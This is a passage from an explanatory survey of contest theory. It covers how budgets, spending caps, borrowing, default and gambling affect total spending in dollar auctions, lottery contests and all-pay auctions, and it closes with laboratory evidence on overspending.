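Between two equal rivals, again only the third derivative of the utility function matters. The function w^1.5 is imprudent and raises spending slightly, whereas the other three risk-loving functions are prudent and lower it. In a larger field the taste for risk outweighs prudence, because a contestant with a small chance of winning adds to its risk by spending more, which a risk lover welcomes. With six contestants and the utility function e^(1.5w), each spends 0.204 for a one-in-six chance of winning 1, and so loses about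 0.037 on average. Imprudent risk lovers spend more than risk-neutral contestants in a field of any size.

Jindapon and Whaley offer these preferences as one explanation for the high spending common in laboratory experiments. A few people with a strong taste for risk could also determine total spending in a contest with mixed risk preferences. Once their total spending exceeds V, a lottery ticket costs more than it returns on average, and risk-neutral and risk-averse contestants stay out. This requires that the risk lovers can pay. Jindapon and Whaley assume that each contestant owns at least as much as the prize is worth, so no budget binds.

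## Fixed budgets and what entry does to them, 1986 to 1997

Limited money can hold down spending even when contestants don't mind risk. The size of the effect depends on the rivals' budgets and on how the contest picks its winner. In one of the earliest models with budgets, each contestant has two and a half times the value of the prize to spend, yet the contest ends after a single small bid.

### The dollar auction

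The model is the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. Two players take turns bidding for a dollar. The higher bidder gets the dollar, but both pay what they bid. A player who is behind loses their bid by quitting, so raising again often looks better, and the two may end up paying far more than a dollar. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out what rational players would do if each had a fixed budget. If both have $2.50 and bid in multiples of five cents, the first player should open with 60 cents and the second should not bid.

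The reasoning works backwards from the budget. A bid of $2.50 wins because the other player can't go higher. A player who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50, since that secures a dollar. From $1.50 the same move would cost a full dollar, and O'Neill assumes that players don't bid when they would only break even. The first player to reach $1.55 has therefore effectively won, because the other can't profit from raising. By the same argument, a player at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, while a player who has bid nothing would have to pay $1.55 to win a dollar. An opening bid of 60 cents therefore wins, and the first player makes 40 cents.

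For other budgets, the opening bid is what remains after subtracting 95 cents (the prize less one step) as many times as possible while leaving at least five cents. Raising each bidder's budget from $2.85 to $2.90 therefore lowers the opening bid, and with it spending, from 95 cents to five cents.

O'Neill concludes that escalation in the dollar auction depends on some irrationality in the bidders, and that the auction is not a trap in itself. He compares it to international escalation, in which governments also commit resources that they will not get back, but he also lists differences between the two. His solution is hard to apply to governments because they seldom know each other's limits exactly, and a five-cent change in a limit can change the solution completely.

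Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, also study a version in which players can raise their bids by only one small step at a time. Without budget limits, this version has many equilibria. In one of them, each player quits at each turn with a probability equal to the step divided by the prize. With a one-dollar prize and five-cent steps, that probability is one in twenty, and total spending averages about a dollar. If at least one player has a known limit, there is a single equilibrium, in which the player with the larger budget wins for five cents at most. When the bidding nears the smaller budget, the richer player continues because the poorer one is about to run out of money, so the poorer one quits. Foreseeing this, the poorer player quits a step earlier, and so on back to the first bid. The same argument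 applies to a limit of a thousand dollars, though real bidders seem unlikely to reason back through so many steps.

### Research budgets in patent races

A race for a patent resembles a dollar auction if firms can watch each other's research and respond with more of their own. Leininger (1991), in *Patent competition, rent dissipation, and the persistence of monopoly*, applied the dollar auction to a race between an established monopolist and a firm trying to enter its market. In the 1988 working paper, Leininger reports that the entrant can win and make a profit, even though the patent is worth more to the incumbent, which would keep its monopoly. This is possible because the outcome depends on the firms' research budgets and on who moves first, as well as on what the patent is worth. The budgets also determine the size of the winning bid, and so how much of the profit the race uses up.

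Dekel and his co-authors, who credit Leininger with earlier versions of most of their results, give an example that fits this case. Suppose the patent is worth $13.5 million to an incumbent with a budget of $15 million, and $10.5 million to an entrant with a budget of $20 million. The firms bid in whole millions and can raise by as much as they like. If the incumbent moves first, it can bid $11 million, which is more than the patent is worth to the entrant, and that ends the race. If the entrant moves first, it can bid $6 million. The incumbent would go no higher than $13 million, and the entrant could then afford to jump to $16 million. The jump costs it another $10 million, slightly less than the patent is worth, and takes it beyond the incumbent's budget. The incumbent therefore never bids. (The entrant could also win with a somewhat lower opening bid.)

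In this example each firm's budget is larger than the value of the patent to it. When firms bid once and at the same time, a budget that large makes no difference, because no firm would bid more than the patent is worth to it. When they take turns, a firm can't recover what it has already spent, so it may be willing to spend up to the full value of the patent again to stay in. A large budget can then deter a rival even if the firm never uses most of it.

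Adding firms would not raise spending in these sequential races because, as Dekel and colleagues point out, only the two strongest bidders matter when everyone knows the budgets and values. But access to money matters a great deal, and Leininger concludes that firms' ability to borrow for research could affect how well a patent system works.

### Separate and pooled budgets

In the contests of Tullock and Posner, everyone spends at once and nobody can respond to a rival's opening move. Suppose that n identical, risk-neutral contestants enter a lottery contest and each has a budget B. Without limits, each would spend (n − 1)V/n². If B is smaller than that, another dollar would still return more than a dollar after everyone has spent B, so all of them spend their whole budgets. Total spending is therefore

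X = the smaller of nB and (n − 1)V/n.

In *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, Klunover and Morgan (2019) prove a more general version of this point for two equal rivals. Whenever both spend less than they would without limits, either one would be worse off if it cut its spending below the other's.

The table shows total spending for a prize of 100. In the third column, each contestant has its own budget of 10, so each entrant adds money. In the last column, the contestants split a total budget of 20, so entry makes each share smaller without adding money.

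| Contestants (n) | No limits | Separate budgets of 10 | Pooled budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 8 | 88 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 89 | 89 | 20 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 20 |

Separate budgets of 10 cut spending by more than half when there are two contestants, but have no effect when there are nine or more, because each contestant then wants to spend less than 10. In general, separate budgets stop binding at roughly V/B − 1 contestants, where V is the value of the prize and B is each contestant's budget. At that point, the combined budgets are close to the value of the prize. Budgets of a quarter of the prize or more never bind in a lottery contest. Risk aversion, by contrast, reduces spending more when there are many contestants than when there are two.

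While separate budgets bind, each entrant adds its whole budget to the total. The eighth contestant adds 10, compared with 1.8 if nobody had a limit, because without limits the others would spend less when it entered. Only the third contestant adds less than it would without limits (10 instead of 16.7), and even then the total grows by a larger percentage than it would without limits.

Tight budgets also make entry more attractive. Five contestants with budgets of 10 each expect a profit of 10, compared with only 4 without limits. Suppose entry costs 4 and contestants join as long as they expect to cover it. Without limits, five enter and spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry, which uses up the whole prize of 100. With budgets of 10, seven enter and spend 70 on the contest and 28 on entry, for a total of 98. If only five had entered with these budgets, they would have spent 50 on the contest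 and 70 in total.

A pooled budget caps total spending no matter how many contestants enter. If all the architects in the library competition depend on one bank that will lend $24,000 in total for designs, their combined spending can't exceed $24,000. Some models of the AI race assume a shared pool of this kind. The pool can also be an input, such as the few engineers able to do the work. In that case, more rivals can't increase the amount of work, but they may bid up wages, so spending can rise even though real effort does not.

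Small differences in budgets can have large effects if spending comes in lumps. Klunover and Morgan give the example of a country that needs only a few aircraft to contain a distant crisis but must send an aircraft carrier to get them there. Suppose two rivals in a lottery contest for a prize of 100 must each spend either nothing or at least 49. If their budgets allow it, both spend 49, although each would have spent 25 without the minimum. If each has a budget of 48, neither can compete, and total spending drops from 98 to zero.

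### Unequal budgets

When only some contestants are short of money, those who have more respond to what the others can spend. In a lottery contest, a contestant with enough money still follows the earlier rule, VY/X² = 1, where Y is what its rivals spend together. Total spending is therefore

X = √(VY).

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and one has a budget of 10 and the other has no limit. The poorer rival spends 10 and the richer one spends 21.6, so total spending is 31.6. The richer rival wins 68 per cent of the time.

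In an all-pay auction between the same two rivals, expected total spending is only 10. The richer one can guarantee a win by bidding slightly more than 10, so its expected profit must be at least 90. It has no reason to bid more, because its rival can't go higher. The poorer one expects a profit of zero. Someone always wins the prize of 100 and expected profits add up to 90, so the two must spend 10 between them on average. In equilibrium, the poorer rival stays out nine times in ten and otherwise bids a random amount up to 10. The richer one bids just above 10 nine times in ten and otherwise bids a random amount up to 10, which wins it the prize 199 times out of 200.

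The same argument works with more contestants. If one is richer than all the others and the prize is worth the same to everyone, total spending in an all-pay auction equals the second-largest budget, or V if that is smaller. This follows from a theorem in Siegel's *All-Pay Contests* (2008). A contestant's reach is the highest bid at which it would not lose money if it were certain to win. With one prize, only the contestant with the highest reach makes a profit, which equals what it would keep if it won with a bid equal to the second-highest reach. Siegel's theorem allows the cost of raising money to rise, but it doesn't cover fixed limits on spending. *All-Pay Contests with Constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2011) extended it to contestants with such limits.

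Entry therefore affects the two kinds of contest very differently. The next table covers contests with a prize of 100, one contestant who can afford any sum, and one to four poorer rivals.

| Budgets of the poorer rivals | Total, lottery contest | Spending of the richest, lottery contest | Total, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | 21.6 | 10 |
| 10, 9 | 43.6 | 24.6 | 10 |
| 10, 9, 8 | 52.0 | 25.0 | 10 |
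| 10, 9, 8, 7 | 58.3 | 24.3 | 10 |

In the lottery contest, every newcomer adds its budget to the total spent, and the richest contestant hardly changes its spending. In the all-pay auction, a newcomer raises the total only if it has more money than the second-richest contestant. A newcomer with a budget of 40 would raise the total from 10 to 40, but giving the richest contestant more money would not raise the total.

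The theorem also covers cases where money buys more for some contestants than for others. Total spending then equals what the strongest contestant would have to spend to match the best bid the second-strongest could make. If each dollar counts double for the richest contestant in the table, it can match a budget of 10 by spending 5, so total spending is 5. In one of Siegel's examples, a third firm with a head start joins two others in lobbying for a monopoly. All three spend money, but expected total spending is the same as with two firms.

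The result fails when no contestant is richer than the rest. If two rivals have exactly 10 each, neither can outbid the other. Both spend everything, for a total of 20, and each has an even chance of winning. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, show that k bidders with the same limit spend k times that limit in total if each values an equal share of the prize at more than the limit. Their main case is a legal cap, but they note that the analysis also applies to contestants with limited endowments. If one of two equal rivals gets one more cent, the expected total falls from 20 to about 10. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, therefore exclude ties at the second-longest reach. Exact ties in budgets must be rare in practice, so the lower figure is more useful when contestants know each other's budgets.

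Budgets matter less in an all-pay auction than in an ordinary auction where only the winner pays, because they bind less often when everyone pays (Che and Gale, 1996, *Expected Revenue of All-Pay Auctions and First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions with Budget Constraints*). Suppose two bidders each have 60 and compete for a prize worth 100. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, both would like to bid close to 100, so both bid 60 and the winner pays 60. In an all-pay auction, they each want to bid 50 on average, and their expected total payment is 100, the same as without limits.

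### Why a less decisive contest can use up more of the prize

Without budget limits, two equal rivals spend a total of 50 in the lottery contest and 100 in the all-pay auction. If one rival is limited to 10, the totals are about 32 and 10, so the lottery contest now draws more spending. This helps explain why, in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997), a contest with a lower decisiveness, r, can use up more of the prize than one with a higher r. Che and Gale interpret r as part of a country's political culture, or as something a politician can choose. On that reading, lobbyists can spend less where politicians are more willing to sell favours, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

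The next table gives total spending by two rivals for a prize of 100 at several levels of decisiveness.

| Decisiveness | Neither rival limited | One rival limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| r = 1 (lottery contest) | 50 | 31.6 |
| r = 2 | 100 | 34.5 |
| All-pay auction | 100 | 10 |

At first, greater decisiveness increases spending even when one rival is poor, because the richer rival gets more for each dollar. At r = 2 the richer rival spends 24.5 and wins six times in seven, but the poorer one still gains by spending its 10. Beyond about r = 2.6, the poorer one would lose money by spending its whole budget against the richer one's spending, so the two can't settle on fixed amounts. In the all-pay auction the poorer one usually stays out, and the richer one never needs to bid more than slightly above 10, because that wins for certain.

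When one rival has a limited budget and the other can afford any sum, the lottery contest produces more spending than the all-pay auction if the limited budget is less than half the value of the prize. This reversal of the usual ranking depends on unequal budgets. If both rivals have exactly 10, they spend a total of 20 under either rule.

Che and Gale (1997) also conclude that contestants spend less in total than the prize is worth, even with free entry. They add that total spending may understate the loss when bidders must borrow. In the all-pay auction, spending stays below V for any number of entrants, provided that only one contestant can afford to spend V and no rivals tie for the second-largest budget. In the lottery contest, spending is also below V for any given number of contestants, but it approaches V as more enter if each has a separate budget of the same size. It stays well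 below V only if the entrants' combined budget is limited. For instance, if one contestant can afford any sum and all the others together have 40, total spending can't exceed about 63, however many contestants share the 40.

### Budgets that rivals can't see

Apart from the 1996 comparison with ordinary auctions, these results assume that contestants know each other's budgets. This assumption matters greatly in the all-pay auction. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each has a budget between zero and 100, with all amounts equally likely. If both know the two budgets, their combined spending equals the smaller budget on average, or 33 across all possible budgets. If each knows only its own budget, both spend everything they have, and the total averages 100.

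If both spend their whole budgets, each faces a bid that is equally likely to be any amount between zero and 100, as in an all-pay auction between two rivals with unlimited money, so neither can gain by spending less. If the budgets lie between zero and 50, total spending averages 17 when the rivals know each other's budgets and 50 when they don't. A poor contestant gives up against a rival it knows is richer, but will compete against one that may be poorer. A rich contestant that doesn't know its rival's budget can't tell how little it could spend and still be sure of winning.

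Uncertainty about what the prize is worth to a rival can reduce spending. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, study two bidders who each know only their own value. If the values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100, a bidder with value v bids v²/200. Together the two spend 33 on average, half of the prize's average worth to the winner of 67, even though neither has a budget limit. As the uncertainty disappears and both values approach the same known amount, spending approaches the full value of the prize. Amann and Leininger therefore regard full dissipation as the limit of cases in which dissipation is partial.

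In an all-pay auction where contestants know each other's values, total spending falls as one contestant comes to value the prize more than the other. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, shows that spending need not fall when contestants don't know each other's values. The second-largest-budget result similarly depends on contestants knowing each other's budgets. A company that publishes its accounts, or a government that publishes its military budget, comes closer to meeting that condition than a contestant whose backers might provide more money at any time.

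## Spending caps, borrowing and gambling, from 1998

A spending cap is a limit on each contestant's spending that is set by a rule rather than by the contestant's means, such as a legal limit on campaign donations or a sports league's limit on wages. Contestants seldom have exactly the same budget, but a cap can give them the same limit. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale showed that a cap can increase total spending in an all-pay auction.

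### Why a cap can raise the total

Suppose two lobbyists compete for a favour that is worth 100 to one and 60 to the other, and whoever spends more is certain to win. Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist often gives up, as in the earlier all-pay auction with unequal stakes. It stays out 40 per cent of the time and spends 18 on average. This allows the stronger one to risk low bids, and it spends 30 on average. The expected total is therefore 48. The general formula is

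v₂(v₁ + v₂)/2v₁,

where v₁ is the higher value and v₂ the lower.

Now suppose neither lobbyist may spend more than 29. The stronger one can no longer outbid a rival who spends the maximum. The weaker one can spend 29 for an even chance of a favour worth 60 to it, an average profit of 1, so it always takes part. The stronger one has to match it or lose, so both spend 29 and the total rises to 58. A cap of 20 also leads both to spend the maximum, but the total is only 40.

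| Cap | Expected total spending | Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning | Expected profit of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 40 | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 29 | 58 | 50% | 22 |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 32 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 60 |

A cap increases spending if it lies between v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₁) and v₂/2, here between 24 and 30. With a cap above 30, the weaker lobbyist would lose money if both always spent the maximum. The two then mix bids at the cap with much lower ones, and their average total spending is the same as without a cap. When the cap drops from just above 30 to just below it, that total jumps from 48 to almost 60 because the weaker lobbyist no longer stays out.

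The range of caps that raise total spending disappears if both lobbyists value the favour equally, because neither then deters the other. The range is widest if one values it vastly more, and a cap just below v₂/2 then nearly doubles the total.

The cap has this effect only if it applies to both lobbyists. If only the weaker one is capped at 29, total spending falls to about 26, and if only the stronger one is, it falls to about 32. In either case the capped lobbyist often stays out, as a contestant with a smaller budget does. The effect also depends on the rule for picking the winner. In a lottery contest with the same values, the two lobbyists together spend 37.5 without a cap and 34.6 with a cap of 20. The weaker lobbyist already takes part without the cap, and the cap raises its spending by less than it reduces the stronger one's.

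Che and Gale extend the result to more bidders. If all the bidders value the favour differently, only the two with the highest values spend anything without a cap, but a cap can bring in others. Suppose a third lobbyist values the favour at 57. With a cap of 18, all three spend 18, for a total of 54, whereas the first two alone would have spent 36. As with equal budgets, k lobbyists all spend the maximum if the cap is below the k-th highest value divided by k. The lobbyist with the next highest value stays out if the cap is above that value divided by k + 1. A low cap lets more contestants compete, so it may do little to limit total spending when many are ready to enter.

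Che and Gale suggest that limiting each firm's spending on research and development could likewise raise total research spending and bring an innovation sooner. Their evidence from politics is weak, as they acknowledge. Spending on American congressional campaigns doubled in real terms between 1976 and 1992, after a federal law capped donations, but much else changed in those years and donors could get around the limits.

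### Private values and large fields

In Che and Gale's main model, each lobbyist knows what the favour is worth to the other. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, study contestants who know only their own value. If each extra unit of a bid costs no more than the one before, a cap never raises the average bid, however many contestants there are. In the earlier example, two rivals with private values between zero and 100 spend 33 in total on average. With a cap of 30, everyone with a value above 60 bids 30, and the average total falls to 31. Because neither rival knows in advance who is stronger, there is no known weaker rival whom the cap could encourage to compete again.

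If each extra unit of effort costs a contestant more than the last, a cap can raise the average bid, provided that the field is large enough or the cost rises steeply enough. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for large fields of unequal contestants, even if everyone knows everyone's value. But total effort can rise while its total cost falls. Suppose a large field has enough identical prizes for half the contestants, their values are spread evenly between zero and 100, and the cost of effort grows with its cube. Without a cap, only the half with the highest values competes. A cap that draws in the top two thirds raises total effort by about 6 per cent but cuts total cost by a third, because it replaces the most costly effort with less costly effort by others. The published version, *Bid caps in large contests*, concludes that a strict cap always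 reduces total cost in such fields.

Olszewski and Siegel attribute the difference from Che and Gale's result to the competition each contestant faces. Two unequal rivals face different opponents, so a small change in the cap can suddenly bring the weaker one into the contest. In a large field, everyone faces nearly the same opponents, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect.

This reasoning applies when the number of prizes grows with the field. With a single prize, average spending per contestant is close to zero in a large field even without a cap, so we can't infer the total from the result. Suppose the favour is worth 100 to one lobbyist and 60 to each of 99 others. Without a cap, they spend at most 48 in total on average. With a cap of 0.59 each, all hundred can spend the maximum, for a total of 59. A cap can therefore still raise total spending, as in Che and Gale, when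 many contestants compete for one large prize.

### Caps that contestants can exceed

Real caps are often less strict than those in the models. After the 1999 Israeli elections, the winning candidate's party had to pay a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance rules. American baseball and basketball clubs may exceed their league's salary cap if they pay a "luxury tax" on the excess. In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) use such examples to argue for a model in which contestants can exceed a cap at extra cost. In that model, a cap reduces bids but leaves the expected total cost unchanged.

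This is because each lobbyist is in effect choosing how much to pay in all, including fines. If both face the same rules, whoever pays more also makes the higher bid, so the contest over total payments is the same as before. If the cap is 29 and each dollar above it costs a dollar in fines, the lobbyists with values of 100 and 60 still pay a total of 48 on average, about 42 on the contest and 6 in fines.

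A very steep fine for exceeding a spending limit has a different effect from a strict cap. As the fine gets steeper, the lobbyists' spending on the contest falls towards 35 and the fines they pay approach 13, whereas under a strict cap they would spend 58. The stronger lobbyist can still outbid its rival by going slightly over the limit, so the weaker one still stays out 40 per cent of the time.

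In a reply the same year, Che and Gale argued that a cap with exceptions can still raise total cost if it narrows the gap between unequal lobbyists. They call this an equalising shift, which occurs when the stronger lobbyist has to pay more than before to match a bid that costs the weaker one a given amount. Penalties such as prison can have this effect, but fines do not, even if one lobbyist can raise money more cheaply, because that lobbyist can also raise the money for the fine more cheaply.

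Suppose both lobbyists value the favour at 100, but raising a dollar costs the stronger one only 50 cents' worth of trouble. Without a cap, the weaker one can bid at most 100. The stronger one can match that at a cost of 50, and the expected total cost is 50. With a cap of 70 and a fine of one dollar for each dollar above it, the weaker one can bid at most 85, plus a fine of 15. The stronger one can still match this at half the cost, so the expected total stays at 50. If the penalty is instead a risk of prison that both find as bad as losing 15, matching a bid of 85 costs the stronger one 42.5 plus 15, and the expected total cost rises to 57.5.

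Lobbyists may also use more money and effort in total if a cap limits money but not other effort. A lobbyist who is good at raising funds relies more on money, so a cap can restrict them without affecting a rival who depends on volunteers.

These models assume the politician doesn't care who wins, and the conclusions change again if the politician prefers one side's policy. Pastine and Pastine (2008), in *Politician Preferences, Law-Abiding Lobbyists and Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that lowering a strict cap that already binds always reduces expected total contributions. *Caps on political contributions, monetary penalties and politician preferences* (2009) adds fines for exceeding the cap and finds that a cap then always affects expected cost, and that lowering it can raise total contributions.

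### What borrowing costs

Contestants who can borrow are not limited to their own money, but they have to repay more than they spend on the contest. This is why spending may understate the loss, as Che and Gale noted in their 1997 paper. Suppose many contestants enter a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and each dollar they borrow costs $1.25 to repay. They stop adding to their spending when another dollar returns only $1.25, so in the limit they spend 80 on the contest. They repay 100, and nothing of the prize is left for them. (Interest is a loss to society only if it covers real costs, such as the work of checking borrowers. Otherwise the lenders gain what the contestants lose.)

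A lender may also charge a higher interest rate as a contestant borrows more. Suppose that a contestant buying x units of effort pays 1 + 0.01x per unit, including interest. The rising cost lowers total effort when there are two contestants, but when there are many, each borrows so little that it pays hardly any interest, and total effort approaches 100, just as it would without interest.

The result is different if the cost depends on everyone's borrowing. Lenders may have limited funds for the whole industry, or all contestants may bid for the same scarce equipment. Suppose a unit now costs 1 + 0.01X. With Y again standing for the effort of a contestant's rivals, it stops buying when

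VY/X² = 1 + 0.01(X + x).

As the number of contestants grows, Y approaches X and x becomes negligible, which leaves

X(1 + 0.01X) = V.

For a prize of 100, the solution is about 62 units of effort. The contestants pay 100 for this effort, and the remaining 38 goes to lenders or suppliers.

| Contestants (n) | Effort, cost rises with own borrowing | Amount paid | Effort, cost rises with everyone's borrowing | Amount paid |
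|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 10 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 55.8 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 61.2 | 98.6 |
| Limit | 100 | 100 | 61.8 | 100 |

A shared rise in costs therefore works like a soft version of the pooled budget. It holds down the amount of work, however many rivals enter, but does not stop their total spending from reaching the value of the prize. Effort also grows more slowly than the prize. If the prize is four times as large, the contestants pay four times as much but get only about two and a half times the effort. To estimate racing intensity from company accounts, one would have to separate higher prices from additional work.

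In an all-pay auction, a contestant's own borrowing costs continue to matter in a large field. Most bids are then tiny, but the winning bid is not, so the highest bidders still borrow heavily. Vartiainen's *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions* (2007) gives a formula for total bids when the cost per unit rises with the size of the bid, for instance because money is hard to raise. Suppose the prize is 100 and a bid of x costs 1 + 0.01x per unit. Expected total effort is then about 70 with two equal rivals and approaches 75 as the number of rivals grows, compared with 100 at a constant cost of 1 per unit. With two rivals or many, their combined payments again average 100.

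### When losers don't repay

Borrowing can also push spending above the value of the prize, if losers default and lenders fail to charge for the risk. Suppose contestants in a lottery contest borrow everything they spend, at no interest. The winner repays in full, but a loser defaults on a share d of its debt. A contestant's expected profit is

(x/X)(V − x) − (Y/X)(1 − d)x.

Setting the gain from another dollar to zero, and then treating all contestants as alike, gives

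X = V·q/(1 − dq²), where q = (n − 1)/n.

As n grows, q approaches 1 and total spending approaches V/(1 − d). The next table shows the total for a prize of 100.

| Contestants (n) | No default | Losers default on a fifth | Losers default on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 53 | 57 |
| 5 | 80 | 92 | 118 |
| 10 | 90 | 107 | 151 |
| 100 | 99 | 123 | 194 |
| Limit | 100 | 125 | 200 |

Default makes little difference when there are only two contestants, since each has an even chance of winning and having to repay in full. In a large field, nearly every borrower loses. If losers repay half, a borrowed dollar costs a contestant little more than 50 cents on average, so the contestants borrow until they have spent almost twice the value of the prize. They still pay about the value of the prize themselves, and the lenders lose about the same amount. If losers repay nothing, total spending grows without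 limit as the number of contestants rises, because each still commits nearly half the value of the prize.

The overspending disappears if lenders charge each contestant for its actual chance of default. Suppose there are ten contestants, losers default on half their debt, and lenders break even on average. Each contestant borrows 9, for the usual total of 90. A loser repays 4.5, so the winner must repay 49.5 to cover the lenders' losses on the other nine. A loan like this closely resembles a share in the winnings, which is how investors commonly finance risky young companies. Whether outside money lifts spending above the ceiling of earlier models therefore depends on how well lenders and investors judge the odds. The same question arises for AI companies' debts.

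### Gambling with a small budget

A contestant with too little money to win can also gamble with what it has. In *All-pay Auctions with Budget Constraints and Fair Insurance*, Dulleck, Frijters and Podczeck (2006) consider two contestants with known budgets, s₁ and s₂, where s₁ is the smaller. Before bidding in an all-pay auction, either can take fair gambles, which leave its budget unchanged on average. Both care only about winning, so unspent money is worth nothing to them.

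Suppose the budgets are 10 and 40. Without gambling, the richer contestant always wins by bidding more than 10. With gambling, the poorer one can stake its 10 on a one-in-four chance of 40. If it succeeds, it is on equal terms with its rival and wins half the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore one in eight, or in general

s₁/(2·s₂).

In equilibrium, the richer contestant gambles too. If it always bid 40, the poorer one could gamble for slightly more than 40 and win almost one time in four. The richer one therefore bids a random amount between zero and 80, with every amount equally likely. A bid of x then wins with probability x/80, and since the poorer one's bids can't average more than 10, its chance of winning can't exceed 10/80, or one in eight. The poorer one bids nothing three times in four and otherwise also picks a random amount up to 80. In a lottery contest in which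 both spent everything, the poorer one would win one time in five.

By the same logic, the richest of several contestants has an advantage out of proportion to its budget. In an example with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the richest has half the total money and wins about 57 per cent of the time, while the poorest has a sixth and wins about 14 per cent of the time. The poorest bids nothing about four times in five and otherwise bids at least 3.8 times its budget.

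Dulleck and colleagues also interpret the gamble as a choice of research strategy. A firm in a patent race can investigate everything thoroughly and be sure of a modest advance, or study only part of the problem and hope for a big one. On this reading, a small research budget leads a firm to take bigger technical risks instead of giving up. The assumption that unspent money is worthless suits a research department or a law firm that has received a fixed sum to win a particular contest. It also means contestants always use up their budgets. Gambling changes the size of the bids in any one contest, but total spending still averages s₁ + s₂.

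If contestants value the money they keep, gambling can raise average spending. In the earlier all-pay auction for a prize of 100, one rival has a budget of 10 and the other can afford any sum. Without gambling, they spend 10 in total on average. If the poorer rival can gamble in secret, then in equilibrium it loses everything 55 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up with a random sum of up to about 45, all of which it bids. The richer rival no longer knows how much is enough to win, so it also bids random amounts up to about 45, averaging about 22. Average total spending rises from 10 to about 32, and the poorer rival's chance of winning rises from one in 200 to more than one in five. If the richer rival could see the result of the gamble before bidding, the average total would be no more than 10.

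## Laboratory contests with budgets and risk, 1991 to 2026

In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than theory predicts, and groups of four or more often spend more in total than the prize is worth. Millner and Pratt (1989), in *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking*, argued that observations from outside the laboratory could not settle how much of a prize's value contestants spend trying to win it. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize, the budgets and the number of rivals, and so knows what the theory predicts.

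Three later experiments used the lottery contest to study the effects of budgets and group size. Price and Sheremeta (2011), in *Endowment Effects in Contests*, varied how subjects received the money they could bid. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, varied the size of the budget. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, varied the number of contestants. The table gives average spending per contestant in each experiment's own tokens, along with predictions for risk-neutral contestants.

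| Experiment | Contestants | Prize | Endowment | Predicted | Observed | Observed total as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Sheremeta | 4 | 120 | 120 each round | 22.5 | 42.8 | 1.43 |
| | 4 | 120 | 600 at the start | 22.5 | 52.2 | 1.74 |
| Baik and colleagues | 3 | 180 | 90 each round | 40 | 46.4 | 0.77 |
| | 3 | 180 | 180 each round | 40 | 69.5 | 1.16 |
| | 3 | 180 | 540 each round | 40 | 45.9 | 0.76 |
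| | 3 | 180 | 180 each round, plus a fixed 360 | 40 | 46.6 | 0.78 |
| Lim and colleagues | 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 each round | 250 | 331 | 0.66 |
| | 4 | 1,000 | 1,200 each round | 188 | 300 | 1.20 |
| | 9 | 1,000 | 1,200 each round | 99 | 326 | 2.93 |

In every row the endowment is more than twice the predicted spending, so no budget should bind.

Overspending is common but not universal. Öncüler and Croson (2005), in *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent*, reviewed nine earlier experiments. Six found more spending than predicted, one found about the predicted amount and two found less. In the one that matched the prediction, Jason Shogren and Kyung Hwan Baik gave subjects a table of expected payoffs. The two that found less included contests with several smaller prizes, or with a prize shared in proportion to spending.

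### Risk aversion

Millner and Pratt (1991), in *Risk aversion and rent-seeking*, sorted subjects by risk aversion. The more risk-averse spent less, as Hillman and Katz's model implies, but overall spending still exceeded the risk-neutral prediction. (Öncüler and Croson describe the result as contradicting Hillman and Katz, but they reverse the model's prediction.) According to Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), Millner and Pratt also argued that risk aversion could explain the excess. Two equal, risk-averse rivals can spend more than risk-neutral ones if they are imprudent. But if this explained the excess, one would expect the more risk-averse subjects to have spent more.

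Öncüler and Croson's own experiment shows that overspending can occur even when attitudes to risk should not matter. Players received 30 or 60 chips and spent some of them in a lottery contest. The winner then had a chance of a $20 prize equal to the share of chips it had left. A player with w chips who spends x, against rivals who spend Y together, therefore gets the $20 with probability

[x/(x + Y)] · [(w − x)/w].

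Every player ends up with either $20 or nothing from the game, so cautious and bold players alike should simply maximise this probability. With equal endowments, the solution is

x = (n − 1)w/(2n − 1).

For players with 30 chips, this gives 10 chips each in a group of two and about 13 in a group of four. The students, who were in the United States and Turkey, spent an average of 15.3 chips in groups of two and 17.3 in groups of four. If both players in a pair spend 10 chips, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the $20. If both spend the observed average, each player's chance falls to about one in four.

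If players maximise expected utility, this result can't be explained by a taste for risk, which Jindapon and Whaley offered as a reason for high spending in laboratory contests. Öncüler and Croson suspect short-sightedness instead, because some players wrote afterwards that they had concentrated on getting through the first stage.

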